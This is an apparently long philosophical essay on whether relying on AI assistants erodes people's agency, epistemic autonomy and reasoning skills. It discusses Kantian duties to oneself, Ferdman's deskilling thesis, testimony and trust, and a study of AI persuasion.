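Even if nothing can replace a person's humanity, it does not follow that she must never accept any reduction of it, because people do not have to put protecting an irreplaceable thing above everything else. No other child could replace a couple's daughter, yet they let her cycle to school, despite a small risk of death, because she enjoys it and it makes her independent.

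Lexical priority is a much stronger claim, and Aylsworth and Castro acknowledge that it is striking. They support it with an example from Griffin, who imagines someone proving that he would be much happier if a benevolent despot made all his decisions. Griffin still refuses, saying "I shall want to go on being my own master". They also cite John Stuart Mill, who measured value by happiness but still thought a person's own way of arranging his life was the best for him "because it is his own mode".

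Both passages concern control over a whole life, so they don't support the idea that a person may not accept slightly worse judgement in return for a large benefit. A patient with severe chronic pain might take a drug that stops the pain but makes it harder for her to concentrate and think through her plans. Few people would say that she wrongs herself. A Kantian could reply that severe pain also damages agency, so the drug may protect more of it than it impairs. But her choice seems just as reasonable if the pain doesn't affect her judgement, and Tasioulas objected to the same roundabout explanation when Griffin applied it to torture.

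Aylsworth and Castro's theory can allow the patient's choice, because an imperfect duty does not require a person to keep her judgement as sharp as possible. Lexical priority is therefore plausible, if at all, only for preventing a fall below the minimum level of agency. Any decline above that minimum has to be weighed against what the person gains from it.

### Sticker's objections and duties to oneself

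In *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, Martin Sticker (2026) agrees that Kant's formula of humanity applies to chatbot use but disputes how Aylsworth and Castro apply it. He objects that they use "humanity" ambiguously, and that their argument would absurdly require every student to specialise in the humanities. He also thinks Kant's ban on treating other people as mere means is a better guide to the use of language models than a duty to oneself. Aylsworth and Castro (2026) defend their argument against all three objections in *Using AI, Using Humanity*.

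The charge of ambiguity has some basis in their original paper. They define humanity as the capacity to set and pursue ends, and they quote Kant on a duty to promote the capacity to realise "all sorts of possible ends". Almost any skill helps somebody pursue some end, so on this broad reading the duty would include navigation, mental arithmetic and perhaps typing. But when they explain which losses matter, they mean the narrower ability to reflect on ends and revise them. Their conclusion needs this narrow reading, which leaves out the ability to act on one's ends. Agency requires that too, because a person who judges her ends well but can never bring herself to act on them does not govern her life.

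The objection about specialising fails because an imperfect duty does not require each student to improve her judgement as much as she can. A chemistry student may examine her values in one elective course, or in arguments with her flatmates. Still, the second step of the argument is hard to limit to essays. An optional ethics course is also a good opportunity, and Velleman's swimmer shows that not feeling like it is a poor excuse. Aylsworth and Castro presumably have to say that wanting to study chemistry is a good reason to skip the course, while wanting a free evening is not a good reason to hand an essay over to AI. But a student might use the free evening to build a business, and then she too would be pursuing an end she had set for herself.

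Aylsworth and Castro also claim too much when they call the essay a unique opportunity. Many people who judge their ends well have never written a philosophy paper, and Aylsworth and Castro accept that discussions or oral exams could serve the same purpose. Their argument supports a duty to practise judging one's ends somewhere. If a student's course offers that practice through an essay, the essay is an obvious place to do it.

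Sticker's own proposal concerns other people: he fears that AI may reduce some workers to mere means. He also thinks Kant's philosophy can explain why being a means is valuable, and AI may put that at risk too. These may be serious wrongs, but they differ from the one Aylsworth and Castro describe. Even if no worker suffered from the making or use of a chatbot, a student who relied on it for all her opinions might still lose the ability to form her own. She couldn't work out which capacities to keep from a ban on using others merely as means.

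In *Thinking for Yourself*, Lanzing, Nys and Smits defend a duty to oneself that does not depend on humanities papers. They start from Kant's Enlightenment motto, that people should have the courage to use their own understanding, and from his "wide" duty to develop one's capacities, which, like an imperfect duty, leaves latitude in how to fulfil it. They worry about people who use AI to write speeches, to assess their own performance at work, or to decide whom to vote for and what to look for in a partner. These practices may have bad effects, but Lanzing and colleagues object primarily to the attitude they express. They argue that someone who hands over her thinking disrespects her own rationality and gives the AI system an authority over her beliefs that it should not have.

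They compare this with Kant's prohibition on stupefying oneself with drink. A man who is drunk for one evening keeps all his capacities, but on Kant's view he has failed to respect himself. By the same reasoning, a person could wrong herself the first time she lets a chatbot choose her vote, long before she loses any ability to choose. A person can also lose a capacity without disrespecting herself. For example, a nurse might check every recommendation she gets, yet her judgement slowly weakens because she no longer has to form a view first.

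An objection to attitudes therefore cannot settle which losses are tolerable. It gives people a reason to use their own judgement even when they would lose nothing by not using it. The strength of that reason depends on what the person does with the AI's answer. A voter who asks an assistant to compare two parties on pensions, checks a claim that surprises her and then decides does not seem to disrespect her own mind. Lanzing and colleagues accept that sound use of AI may strengthen people's cognitive capacities, and that self-tracking may help people know themselves.

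### Ferdman's wider list

Perfectionism, in philosophy, is the view that a good life consists in developing and exercising human capacities well. *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) applies this view to AI assistants. In Ferdman's account, people flourish by exercising their capacities to know, to create, to form moral and loving relationships, to use their bodies, and to will, which means making an effort and persevering. The exercise has value as well as the result, so a climber who reaches the summit of Everest has achieved something that a passenger flown there by helicopter has not.

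Aylsworth and Castro are sympathetic to Ferdman but think that a concern with capacities as such is too broad. Ferdman's distinction between skills and capacities answers part of this criticism. She agrees that losing the skill of weaving baskets or writing code may do no harm, but holds that losing a core capacity is always a cause for worry. Forgetting how to use a typewriter ribbon is the loss of a skill, so it doesn't count against her view.

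The disagreement is about people who keep their agency but lose something else. Take a man who can still set, judge and revise his ends but has let assistants and entertainment replace his friendships, until he no longer knows how to comfort anyone or accept comfort. Aylsworth and Castro's argument does not give him a duty to recover these abilities unless he needs them to reflect on how to live. On Ferdman's view, his life has become impoverished, and other people have a moral obligation to maintain surroundings that would have helped him. She is surely right that his loss matters, but her theory does not show that it is as urgent as a loss of agency. Because he still has his agency, he can notice what is missing and try to get it back.

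Ferdman gives the will a special role as a "meta-capacity", because developing any of the other capacities is difficult and takes effort. Ferdman's earlier article, *The Goodness of Technology and Digital Affordances* (2024), argues that digital tools designed to be easy, and in many cases addictive, probably weaken the will and the capacities that depend on it. If so, the will belongs among the required capacities. A person who knows she ought to leave her job but can never make herself write the resignation letter can't fully act on her ends.

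Whether easy tools weaken the will in general is an empirical question, but Ferdman's argument rests largely on an analogy with skills, which fade without practice. Washing machines removed much hard work from people's lives, and it would be strange to conclude that their owners can't persevere. She replies that automation now reaches many activities at once, including writing, searching, planning, navigating and deciding, so people may have few places left to practise making an effort. This breadth makes the danger more credible, but it isn't evidence that anyone's will has weakened.

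Ferdman's claim that the problem is structural is more persuasive. People develop capacities as they develop skills, through years of trying, failing and correcting themselves. They usually need mentors, who show them how to do it and also that it is worth doing. Their surroundings must also encourage practice, as a library encourages reading. When AI systems take over the activities in which people used to practise, fewer people master the capacity, fewer come to value it, and newcomers find fewer mentors. Ferdman calls such surroundings "capacity-hostile". She thinks it unrealistic to expect individuals to resist them by willpower, especially when willpower is itself at risk.

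Ferdman's main example is an assistant that plans its user's life. She contrasts forming a plan with following one. A user might ask the assistant how to find a partner or end a quarrel with a friend, adjust the plan it suggests, and carry it out. The user has then responded to a prompt, but has not settled the question for herself or fitted the answer together with her other intentions. Ferdman holds that following the assistant's plan in this way is worth less than forming one's own, even if the assistant's plan is good and matches the user's values.

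But Ferdman allows that a person may hand over her schedule to such an assistant, or discuss her goals with it, if this leaves her free to exercise her capacities elsewhere. Good human mentors eventually withdraw, and she suggests designing assistants to do the same by teaching people to plan and then encouraging them to stop asking for help.

This shifts some of the responsibility away from the user. Telling a student that she has a duty to herself is unlikely to be enough if her classmates all submit generated essays, her teachers no longer comment on drafts, and her scholarship depends on her grades. Aylsworth and Castro partly agree, holding that teachers, administrators and legislators have duties to make worthwhile assignments possible. In the summary of a talk, Ferdman goes further and proposes a political morality that regulates against capacity-hostile AI environments. Such regulation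 would be easier to justify to the public if it protected the ability to judge one's own ends, because citizens who disagree about whether creativity or sociability is essential to a good life all need that ability to have the disagreement.

### Autonomy as a great good that can be traded

Welfarists hold that what matters in the end is how well people's lives go for them. They can value autonomy very highly, but they still weigh it against other goods. Some value it for its results, because people usually know their own tastes and circumstances better than anyone who might decide for them, and so tend to do better when they decide for themselves. Others think governing one's own life is part of what makes it go well, alongside pleasure, friendship and achievement.

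Welfarism that values autonomy only for its results protects it weakly. If an assistant knew a woman's tastes and circumstances better than she did, and chose better for her, this kind of welfarist could not object to her handing over all her decisions. A welfarist who counts autonomy as part of a good life can object that she would lose something valuable even if every choice turned out well.

This second version can also explain why Griffin refuses the despot. If he will want to remain his own master, as he says, life under the despot would deprive him of something he wants very much, and he might be worse off overall even if he felt happier. The example therefore fits equally well with the view that autonomy is worth a great deal and the view that no amount of anything else could make up for losing it.

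Welfarists can account for ordinary trades more easily. Parents of a newborn accept months of broken sleep, during which they think less clearly, even about their own plans. Patients in pain accept a duller mind in exchange for relief. People judge such trades by how much they lose, for how long, and what they get in return, as welfarists say they should.

Welfarists have a harder time with trades of the whole capacity, because they have to allow that some amount of happiness would in principle justify giving up self-government for good, and many people find this unacceptable. They can reply that no real offer comes with a guarantee. Someone who gave up her judgement entirely could not check whether the promised happiness had arrived, demand better terms or change her mind about what happiness is. A careful welfarist would therefore refuse nearly every such offer, because accepting would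 remove the means of discovering a mistake.

In practice, she and the Kantian agree about most cases. Both would protect the minimum very strongly, and both can accept some decline above it for a good enough reason. They disagree about an imaginary offer of guaranteed happiness in exchange for losing these capacities completely. People can decide how much of their thinking to give to an AI assistant without settling that case.

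### Krook's "happy slave"

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, holds that no reward could adequately compensate people for losing the ability to decide for themselves. He imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of human tasks on its own and does them better than people do. It acts in humanity's interests. People let it decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, because their own decisions would bring worse results, and they gradually lose the ability to decide.

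Krook supports this with the thought experiment of the happy slave. Defenders of slavery in the American South, such as George Fitzhugh in 1857, claimed that enslaved people were happy and that food, shelter and security made up for their lack of freedom. Krook answers by citing Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook argues that nobody without freedom can be truly happy, even if they look contented.

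This answer refutes Fitzhugh, but it does not show that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy, which is the claim Krook needs. If enslaved people were not happy, the slaveholders' bargain failed because its supposed benefit did not exist. Krook would have to consider someone who really is happy and argue that she has still lost too much. A welfarist can condemn slavery without reservation and leave open whether happiness could compensate for lost autonomy.

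Krook's prediction also fits badly with his principle. He says that once AGI is much smarter than people, it will become illogical for them to make their own choices and get worse outcomes. But if no reward can make up for losing autonomy, it would still be logical for them to make their own choices. Perhaps he means only that people will find it illogical. That is a plausible fear about convenience, but it doesn't support his claim about the value of autonomy.

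Slavery is a poor comparison in other respects. Slaveholders held people by violence, sold them away from their families and punished them for trying to leave. A person who relies on an assistant usually chose it and is free to stop using it. Slavery took away people's freedom to act on their judgement, but Douglass plainly kept his judgement and used it to condemn slavery. A user of an assistant may instead keep every legal freedom and slowly lose the ability to use those freedoms.

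Krook's other analogy, conservatorship, is closer. A court puts a person who cannot decide in her own interests under the care of a guardian, who is supposed to act for her good. The court steps in because she is already incapable, whereas a capable person who hands her decisions to an assistant becomes incapable afterwards. If someone later cited her poor judgement as a reason to let the assistant keep deciding, they would be justifying her reliance on it by a harm that the reliance had caused.

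One part of the comparison with slavery does apply to voluntary reliance. In republican political thought, a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over her, even if he never uses it. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, gives the example of an uncle who pays a student's tuition and could stop whenever she displeases him, and applies the idea to people who rely on chatbots such as Grok. A company that can change how an assistant answers, or what it costs, has some power of this kind over anyone who cannot manage without the assistant, even if she is happy with the service.

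How much power an AI assistant has over its user depends on whether she can stop using it. Another Prindle Institute essay points out that consent covers particular things for a particular time, and describes a homeowner who cancels a job she had given an AI assistant, only to learn that the order has already reached the contractor. Better software could prevent that, but it could not help a woman who has the right to cancel everything and can no longer judge whether she should. As long as she keeps that judgement, she can let the assistant choose her meals, holidays and clothes without becoming anything like a slave.

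## Epistemic autonomy: relying on AI for what to believe

A person who judges her goals well still needs true beliefs to act on them, and she gets most of her beliefs from other people. A woman deciding whether her mother should move into a care home relies on claims about dementia, house prices and the law that she has never investigated. Epistemic autonomy means governing one's own beliefs, including choosing whom or what to trust. Philosophers have understood this in at least three ways, and each implies that people should keep different capacities once they can ask an AI assistant.

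### Three conceptions of epistemic autonomy

If autonomy means self-reliance, an autonomous person collects the evidence and draws conclusions without help. Few philosophers defend this view, but Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, connects it with the common social media advice to "do your own research".

By contrast, someone who governs her trust may take nearly all her beliefs from others, as long as she decides whom to believe, about what, and for how long. Levy attributes a similar view to the philosopher Vega-Encabo, who identifies autonomy especially with deciding when to think for oneself and when to defer.

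Other philosophers think autonomy requires a grasp of reasons. *Why Think for Yourself?* (Matheson 2022) quotes Sandy Goldberg's definition of an autonomous person as someone who judges on the basis of reasons she has, appreciates their significance, and could explain how they bear on her conclusion. Matheson also quotes Nathan King's phrase that autonomy means "thinking for ourselves, not by ourselves", so she may have been given those reasons by someone else.

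| Conception | Capacities to preserve | When a person may accept an assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Finding evidence, testing claims, calculating, drawing conclusions | When she has worked it out again for herself |
| Governing one's trust | Remembering where a belief came from, comparing sources, noticing conflicts and motives, changing one's mind about a source | When she has good reason to rely on the assistant for that kind of question |
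| Grasp of reasons | Following an explanation, restating it, judging its strength, applying it to new cases | When she can explain why it is right |

The woman who reads out a chatbot's reasons for her opinions on rent control is not self-reliant and does not grasp the reasons she reads. Whether she governs her trust depends on whether anything could lead her to stop believing the chatbot.

### Hardwig's case against self-reliance

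*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a list of things Hardwig believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig's argument depends on an unusual kind of reason, which is a reason to believe that someone else has good reasons. Suppose a cardiologist has evidence that a patient's irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient does not have this evidence and might not understand it. He may still have good reasons to believe that the cardiologist has good reasons, because he knows that she has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig holds that this makes the patient's belief rational, since otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would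 become less rational as their culture learned more.

Hardwig also argues that a layperson who overrules an expert usually does worse than one who defers. The patient can raise an objection, but only someone with the cardiologist's training can tell whether it is a good one. Even scientists depend on each other. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, who divided up more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted to measure. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

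He allows exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer if he has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgement, or admit that he is choosing on some basis other than reason.

AI assistance therefore cannot be required to preserve self-reliance, since nobody had it before AI. But Hardwig's defence of deferring applies only partly to assistants. He defines an expert as someone who has made a sustained inquiry, and insists that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. An assistant that answers a question about a medicine has not normally run a trial. At best it passes on what researchers found, as a well-read friend might. Its user needs some reason to think that the answer originated with people who had evidence, and that nothing important changed as it was passed on.

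### When an authority's belief replaces one's own reasons

*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) defends a more demanding kind of deference than weighing an expert's opinion alongside other evidence. Under Zagzebski's preemption thesis, which she models on Joseph Raz's account of political authority, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons on the question rather than merely adding to them. *Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of Zagzebski's book of the same name, sets out the companion condition that the person would have had just as much reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed it.

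Zagzebski gives two ways a person can be justified in treating someone as an authority. The person may judge conscientiously that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work it out herself. Or she may judge that a belief she takes from the authority is more likely to survive her later reflection.

A hypothetical case shows why it might be better to replace one's own reasons with an AI's answer than to weigh the two together. A birdwatcher has an app that names 95 out of 100 songs correctly, while she gets 70 right by ear. If she always follows the app, she will be right 95 times. If she overrules it in the ten cases where she feels surest, she gains only if she is right more often than the app in those ten, and feeling sure does not show that she is. Unless she has some independent way to pick out the app's mistakes, weighing its answer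 against her own will tend to make her less accurate than following the app.

Arnon Keren has objected that a believer who disagrees with an expert can suspend judgement and so at least avoid a false belief, whereas someone deciding whether to sell shares has no such third option. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, so a person does best to follow the authority both in believing and in suspending judgement.

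*Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) takes up a further question, which duties towards experts would remain if preemption were wrong.

 

A modest answer to the question in *Making sense of epistemic authority* is that a layperson should still give an expert's view far more weight than her own guess.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it has problematic results. One difficulty arises when the birdwatcher and the app agree. Suppose she heard the song in a reed bed and knows that only one of the likely species lives in reeds. If the app's verdict replaces this reason, she understands less well why the answer is right and has no other basis for her belief if the app later proves faulty. She may also forget reasons she sets aside for years, and she would need those reasons to notice a mistake.

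Zagzebski counts even a GPS device as an authority in her sense. But a GPS answers only one kind of question, and a driver soon finds out whether it was right. An AI assistant answers questions about recipes, tax and chest pain in the same fluent prose. Users have to apply Zagzebski's test to each subject separately, because a good record on recipes gives them no reason to let the assistant replace their judgement about chest pain.

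### Levy and Matheson on thinking for oneself

Levy wants philosophers to stop treating intellectual autonomy as a virtue. He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down". They explain that people with this virtue usually listen respectfully, and refuse to listen only when the person and the time warrant it. He thinks "intellectual autonomy" is nearly as misleading a name, since its defenders all concede that an autonomous thinker mostly relies on others. He proposes "intellectual interdependence" instead.

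Before adopting other people's beliefs, an interdependent thinker looks for signs of competence and for agreement among experts, considers whether a speaker shares her values, and notices when a claim is implausible. She also depends on others to learn which questions have answers. A layperson can't tell by common sense whether intelligent life elsewhere in the universe is nearly certain or extremely unlikely, so she needs experts even to know that she should not form a firm opinion.

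Matheson defends thinking for oneself, but first shows why it can seem odd. A hockey fan hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky would lead the league in points even without his 894 goals. If the fan went through the score sheets himself, he would waste his time and probably miscount. Matheson therefore has to explain why a novice should ever examine a question that experts have settled.

Levy summarises Matheson as arguing that someone who looks into a question herself may come to understand why the experts' conclusion is true, or at least how the debate is laid out. She is also better prepared for counter-evidence. Suppose two people believe that a vaccine is safe, one because her doctor told her and the other because she has also read about how the trials worked. Both then see an article about deaths among vaccinated people. The one who read about the trials may know to ask how many deaths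 to expect in a group that size anyway. The other cannot tell whether her doctor had considered the point.

Levy could reply that she should go back to the doctor, and often she should. He also doubts that people can understand much outside the few fields they have immersed themselves in. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain familiar things, and Levy regards this as a by-product of sensibly relying on others. If he is right, people cannot be required to grasp the reasons for everything they believe. Matheson's argument supports a more limited requirement, that a person should understand enough in some areas to recognise a good explanation and to know what it is like to find a mistake.

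### Moral testimony and moral understanding

Many philosophers think that deferring is more troubling for moral questions than for factual ones. Alison Hills gave an influential explanation in 2009. In her example, a woman who has always enjoyed eating meat begins to have doubts, asks a friend she knows to be reliable, and accepts on the friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that the woman may now know that it is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding.

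On Hills's account, understanding why an act is wrong means being able to follow someone else's explanation, give it in one's own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons for it, and do the same in similar cases where the reasons differ slightly. Hills thinks people need this understanding to act well for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. By contrast, a person who only wants to catch a train needs the departure time, and it hardly matters whether she understands the timetable.

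The main reply is that moral deference can still be reasonable. Zagzebski agrees that nobody can gain moral understanding from testimony alone, but she holds that people can justifiably take moral beliefs on authority, just as they can other beliefs. Paulina Sliwa points out that people rightly ask for moral advice when a decision is hard or when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their view. Testimony alone doesn't give understanding in other subjects either, since someone who believes in relativity because a physicist told her does not thereby understand it.

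These replies are convincing about single beliefs, but less so about a person who defers on every moral question. Rational agency includes judging one's own ends by reasons, and someone who never grasps why anything matters cannot do that, however reliable her adviser. She could still do it without understanding relativity. Moral deference therefore differs from scientific deference because of what people need moral beliefs for, and this would be true even if moral testimony were good evidence.

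Baril makes a related point against Zagzebski, that reaching moral and religious beliefs through one's own understanding may be an important part of living well. Taken alone, this point would mean that losing such understanding reduces a person's quality of life. For the few beliefs that settle what a person lives for, losing it also reduces their agency.

### What a user can check

Patients who doubt their doctor can look for the usual signs of a bad expert, though Hardwig warns that this will expose only the more obvious quacks. An AI assistant offers fewer of these signs, because it has no colleagues who know its reputation and it can use expert vocabulary on any subject. Users can ask who built it and what that company gains from their trust, but knowing this seldom helps them judge a particular answer.

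Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, stress source monitoring, the mental processes by which people keep track of whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone. People need this to discount a source that later proves unreliable. Gutoreva and colleagues fear that assistants make source monitoring harder by combining searching, selecting, summarising and presenting. A person who reads three websites may remember that an alarming figure came from a company selling a remedy. If an assistant blends all three into one paragraph, she may remember only the figure. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

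Users still have some good ways to check what an assistant tells them. They can open a document it cites to see whether it supports the claim, ask someone with no connection to the assistant, or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. How well these checks work depends on the question.

### A drug and a moral question

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin has a sore knee and asks an assistant whether he can safely take ibuprofen. He should not take it without medical advice, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Working out the answer himself would require years of studying pharmacology, and he might still get it wrong. He has good reason to defer instead, and the main question is whom he should defer to.

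He can read the leaflet in the packet and ring a pharmacist, who can look up his other medicines and is answerable for the advice. He can also notice whether the assistant asked what else he was taking before it answered. If the assistant tells him that the combination is safe but the leaflet warns against it, he should stop and ask the pharmacist. He should not wait to see whether the combination harms him, because the first sign of a mistake could be a haemorrhage. He can be safe without understanding why the drugs interact, though understanding it might make him suspicious of aspirin too.

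Now suppose he asks the assistant whether euthanasia is wrong. His sister has motor neurone disease, lives in a country that permits euthanasia, and wants his support. Parts of his question are factual, such as what the law requires, how her illness will probably progress, and what palliative care could do for her. He can handle these much as he handled the ibuprofen question.

The moral part has no equivalent of the pharmacist. Thoughtful people who have studied euthanasia for decades disagree about it, and both Hardwig and Matheson hold that a layperson who defers to divided experts should suspend judgement. But he still has to answer his sister. If the assistant tells him that euthanasia is permissible when a competent adult repeatedly asks for it, then even if this is true, he won't know whether it applies to a request she makes in a week of despair, or to an uncle with dementia who signed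 a form eight years ago. To answer those questions, he needs the abilities Hills describes.

The assistant can help him acquire them by setting out the strongest reasons on each side, describing cases that test his first reaction, and pointing out where two of his opinions conflict. He could get the same help from a good friend or a priest. Whoever helps him, he should be able to explain his answer to his sister afterwards, and change it if she tells him something new.

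### What persuasion experiments show

Governing their own trust can protect people only if they can notice when a source misleads them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they can. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI system or a human, and compared the results with a control group who chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

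The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved participants 8.3 points further than the control conversation, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

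The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, so it does not prove that the claims changed people's minds.

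A person who hears 37 good reasons to change her mind ought to change it, so being persuaded is not a failure of autonomy. More worryingly, participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. False claims were about as closely associated as true ones with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

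Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no lasting effect on donations. Such effects might not have time to fade in people who use an assistant daily, but the researchers did not test repeated conversations.

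The experiments show how people judge claims during a short, fast exchange with a stranger who wants to persuade them. They don't show that anyone has lost a capacity through using AI, and they didn't test whether participants could later have found the errors using other sources. Most assistants also have no instruction to change a user's mind about a policy. But the results count against the idea that people can decide what to trust just by sensing which claims are false. People need to know what kind of source they are dealing with and have time to consult another. Knowing the subject may help a little, since the AI systems' lead over humans was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

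### When millions rely on one source

A user may be right to trust an assistant that is more accurate than she is, even if a society becomes worse at finding the truth when everyone does so. The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, shows how this can happen. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they all adopt the answer of one assistant that is right 90% of the time. Each person is right far more often, but the majority is right only 90% of the time because everyone makes the same mistakes.

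People's mistakes were never independent, since people read the same newspapers and talk to each other. And if each person is more likely to be wrong than right, as laypeople may well be on a technical question, adding more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. On such questions a good shared source is an improvement. The danger of a shared source is greatest where people know different things from their own lives, such as whether a new benefits system is working in their town.

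To the suggestion that groups need independent thinkers, Levy replies that disagreement helps when institutions give it a useful form, as journals do when they ask anonymous reviewers to criticise a paper. This is a good reply as long as the reviewers don't all consult the same assistant. Matheson notes that one more novice thinking about climate change will hardly improve what society knows, so no single user has much reason to avoid relying on AI for the sake of the group.

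The companies that build assistants also gain power from this. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could influence public disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. Gutoreva and colleagues would require AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. Such rules would help, but a user who sees five sources chosen by one assistant still depends on that assistant's selection.

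### Is it enough to be able to give, limit and withdraw trust?

From the arguments so far, the minimum for epistemic autonomy seems to be that a person can trust a source for a reason, limit that trust to the subjects where the reason applies, and withdraw it when the reason fails. She does not have to be able to check most of what she believes.

This minimum fits ordinary judgements about who has kept control of their beliefs. The patient who follows his cardiologist's advice meets it if he would seek a second opinion after learning that a drug company pays her. The man with the sore knee meets it when he treats the leaflet as evidence against what the assistant told him. A cult member who treats every failed prophecy as a test of faith does not meet it, even if he can recite long arguments for his beliefs.

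The minimum standard must not require people to be good at detecting false claims, because the participants in Hackenburg's experiments would fail it, as would most of the population. A more realistic requirement is that a person's trust should respond to evidence she can recognise, such as a broken promise, a contradiction, an obvious motive or a warning from someone with nothing to gain. People who meet this requirement can still often be fooled.

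The minimum is too weak for beliefs about what is worth pursuing. A woman could choose her moral advisers carefully, drop them when they prove hypocritical, and still understand none of the reasons they give her. She would govern her trust well but be unable to judge whether her own goals are worth pursuing. For those beliefs, she also needs some grasp of the reasons. An assistant that influences a user's values raises further problems.

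### Asking an assistant whether to trust assistants

The hardest objection is that a user can also delegate decisions about whom to trust and how much. She can ask the assistant how reliable it is on medical questions and trust it accordingly, or ask a second assistant to check the first. If she may delegate her beliefs about drugs, it is unclear why she may not delegate her beliefs about whom to trust.

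Hardwig described this problem in people's reliance on human experts. A patient can ask other doctors about his cardiologist, but then he relies on them too, so he has only "extended and refined" his dependence. If such checking is good enough for patients, it might seem good enough for users of AI.

Relying on others to check a claim is good enough when the checkers can catch different mistakes. A pharmacist, a regulator and a second doctor have separate training, see different evidence, and may lose their jobs for different errors. Two AI assistants may have learned from much the same text, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. An assistant's claim that it is reliable is even weaker evidence, because a faulty assistant might make the same claim.

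But suppose an assistant were better than its user at rating sources, including itself, and had a long public record to prove it. Zagzebski's preemption thesis would then seem to require the user to let its ratings replace her own. Zagzebski's partial answer is that an authority is justified by the person's own conscientious judgement that she will do better by believing it. Zagzebski also argues that nobody can test all her faculties without relying on some of them, so every chain of checks ends in some trust in oneself, and a user can reduce her own part in the chain but not remove it.

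Standing at the end of the chain is not enough to show that a person governs her trust, because someone who decided years ago to believe whatever her assistant told her stands there too. She governs her trust today only if she could still withdraw it, and for that she needs evidence the assistant did not supply. For example, her knee might swell after she takes the pills, a clerk might tell her that the form it recommended expired last year, or a friend she respects might say it has misunderstood her marriage. She must be able to treat such evidence as a reason to doubt the assistant, and not only as something for it to explain away.

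To govern her trust, a user needs to observe some things for herself and follow at least simple explanations. She can delegate almost any particular check, including most checks on her sources, but if she loses these abilities altogether, she can no longer withdraw her trust for a reason.

Some errors never show up in anyone's daily life. A drug may raise the risk of a rare cancer twenty years later, and no single patient could connect the two. A person who uses an AI assistant depends on researchers, regulators and journalists to discover such mistakes for her. If they all took their answers from the same assistant, she could keep every ability that the minimum requires and still have no way to find out that the assistant was wrong.

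## Reasoning skill: what people lose when AI reasons for them

A person can withdraw her trust for a reason only if she can still reason, and people now ask AI assistants to do much of their reasoning too. But reasoning consists of several abilities, and a person can lose some of them and still govern her life.

### The parts of reasoning

Suppose a nurse in Leeds is offered a job in London that pays 15% more. She recalls what she spends on rent and calculates how much of the extra pay London rents would take. She produces arguments for and against moving, then evaluates them, for instance by asking whether one friend's lonely year in London is evidence that she would be lonely too. She also monitors her own certainty, and may notice that she is sure about the money but only guessing about the loneliness. She needs persistence as well, because thinking about the decision is tedious and upsetting.

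She could hand over much of this and keep her agency. She can look up a figure she has forgotten, and a calculator can do the subtraction. A friend or an assistant can suggest arguments that hadn't occurred to her. But she can't give up recall and argument entirely. If she never remembered what she had decided or why, she couldn't stick to a plan or revise it. And to judge an argument, she often has to think of an objection that nobody has mentioned.

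Evaluation is much harder to do without, because a person who can't tell a good reason from a bad one can't judge her own goals. The nurse may sensibly accept an assistant's assessment of London rents, but if she could never judge the reasons that bear on how she wants to live, the assistant would in effect be choosing for her.

Monitoring is the other strong candidate for a required capacity. Nobody has time to examine every belief, so people rely on a feeling of doubt to decide which ones to check. If the nurse felt equally sure of everything, she would never see a reason to think again or ask for help, even if she were good at evaluating arguments. An assistant could warn her when she was likely to be wrong, but the warning would help only if it made her doubt herself.

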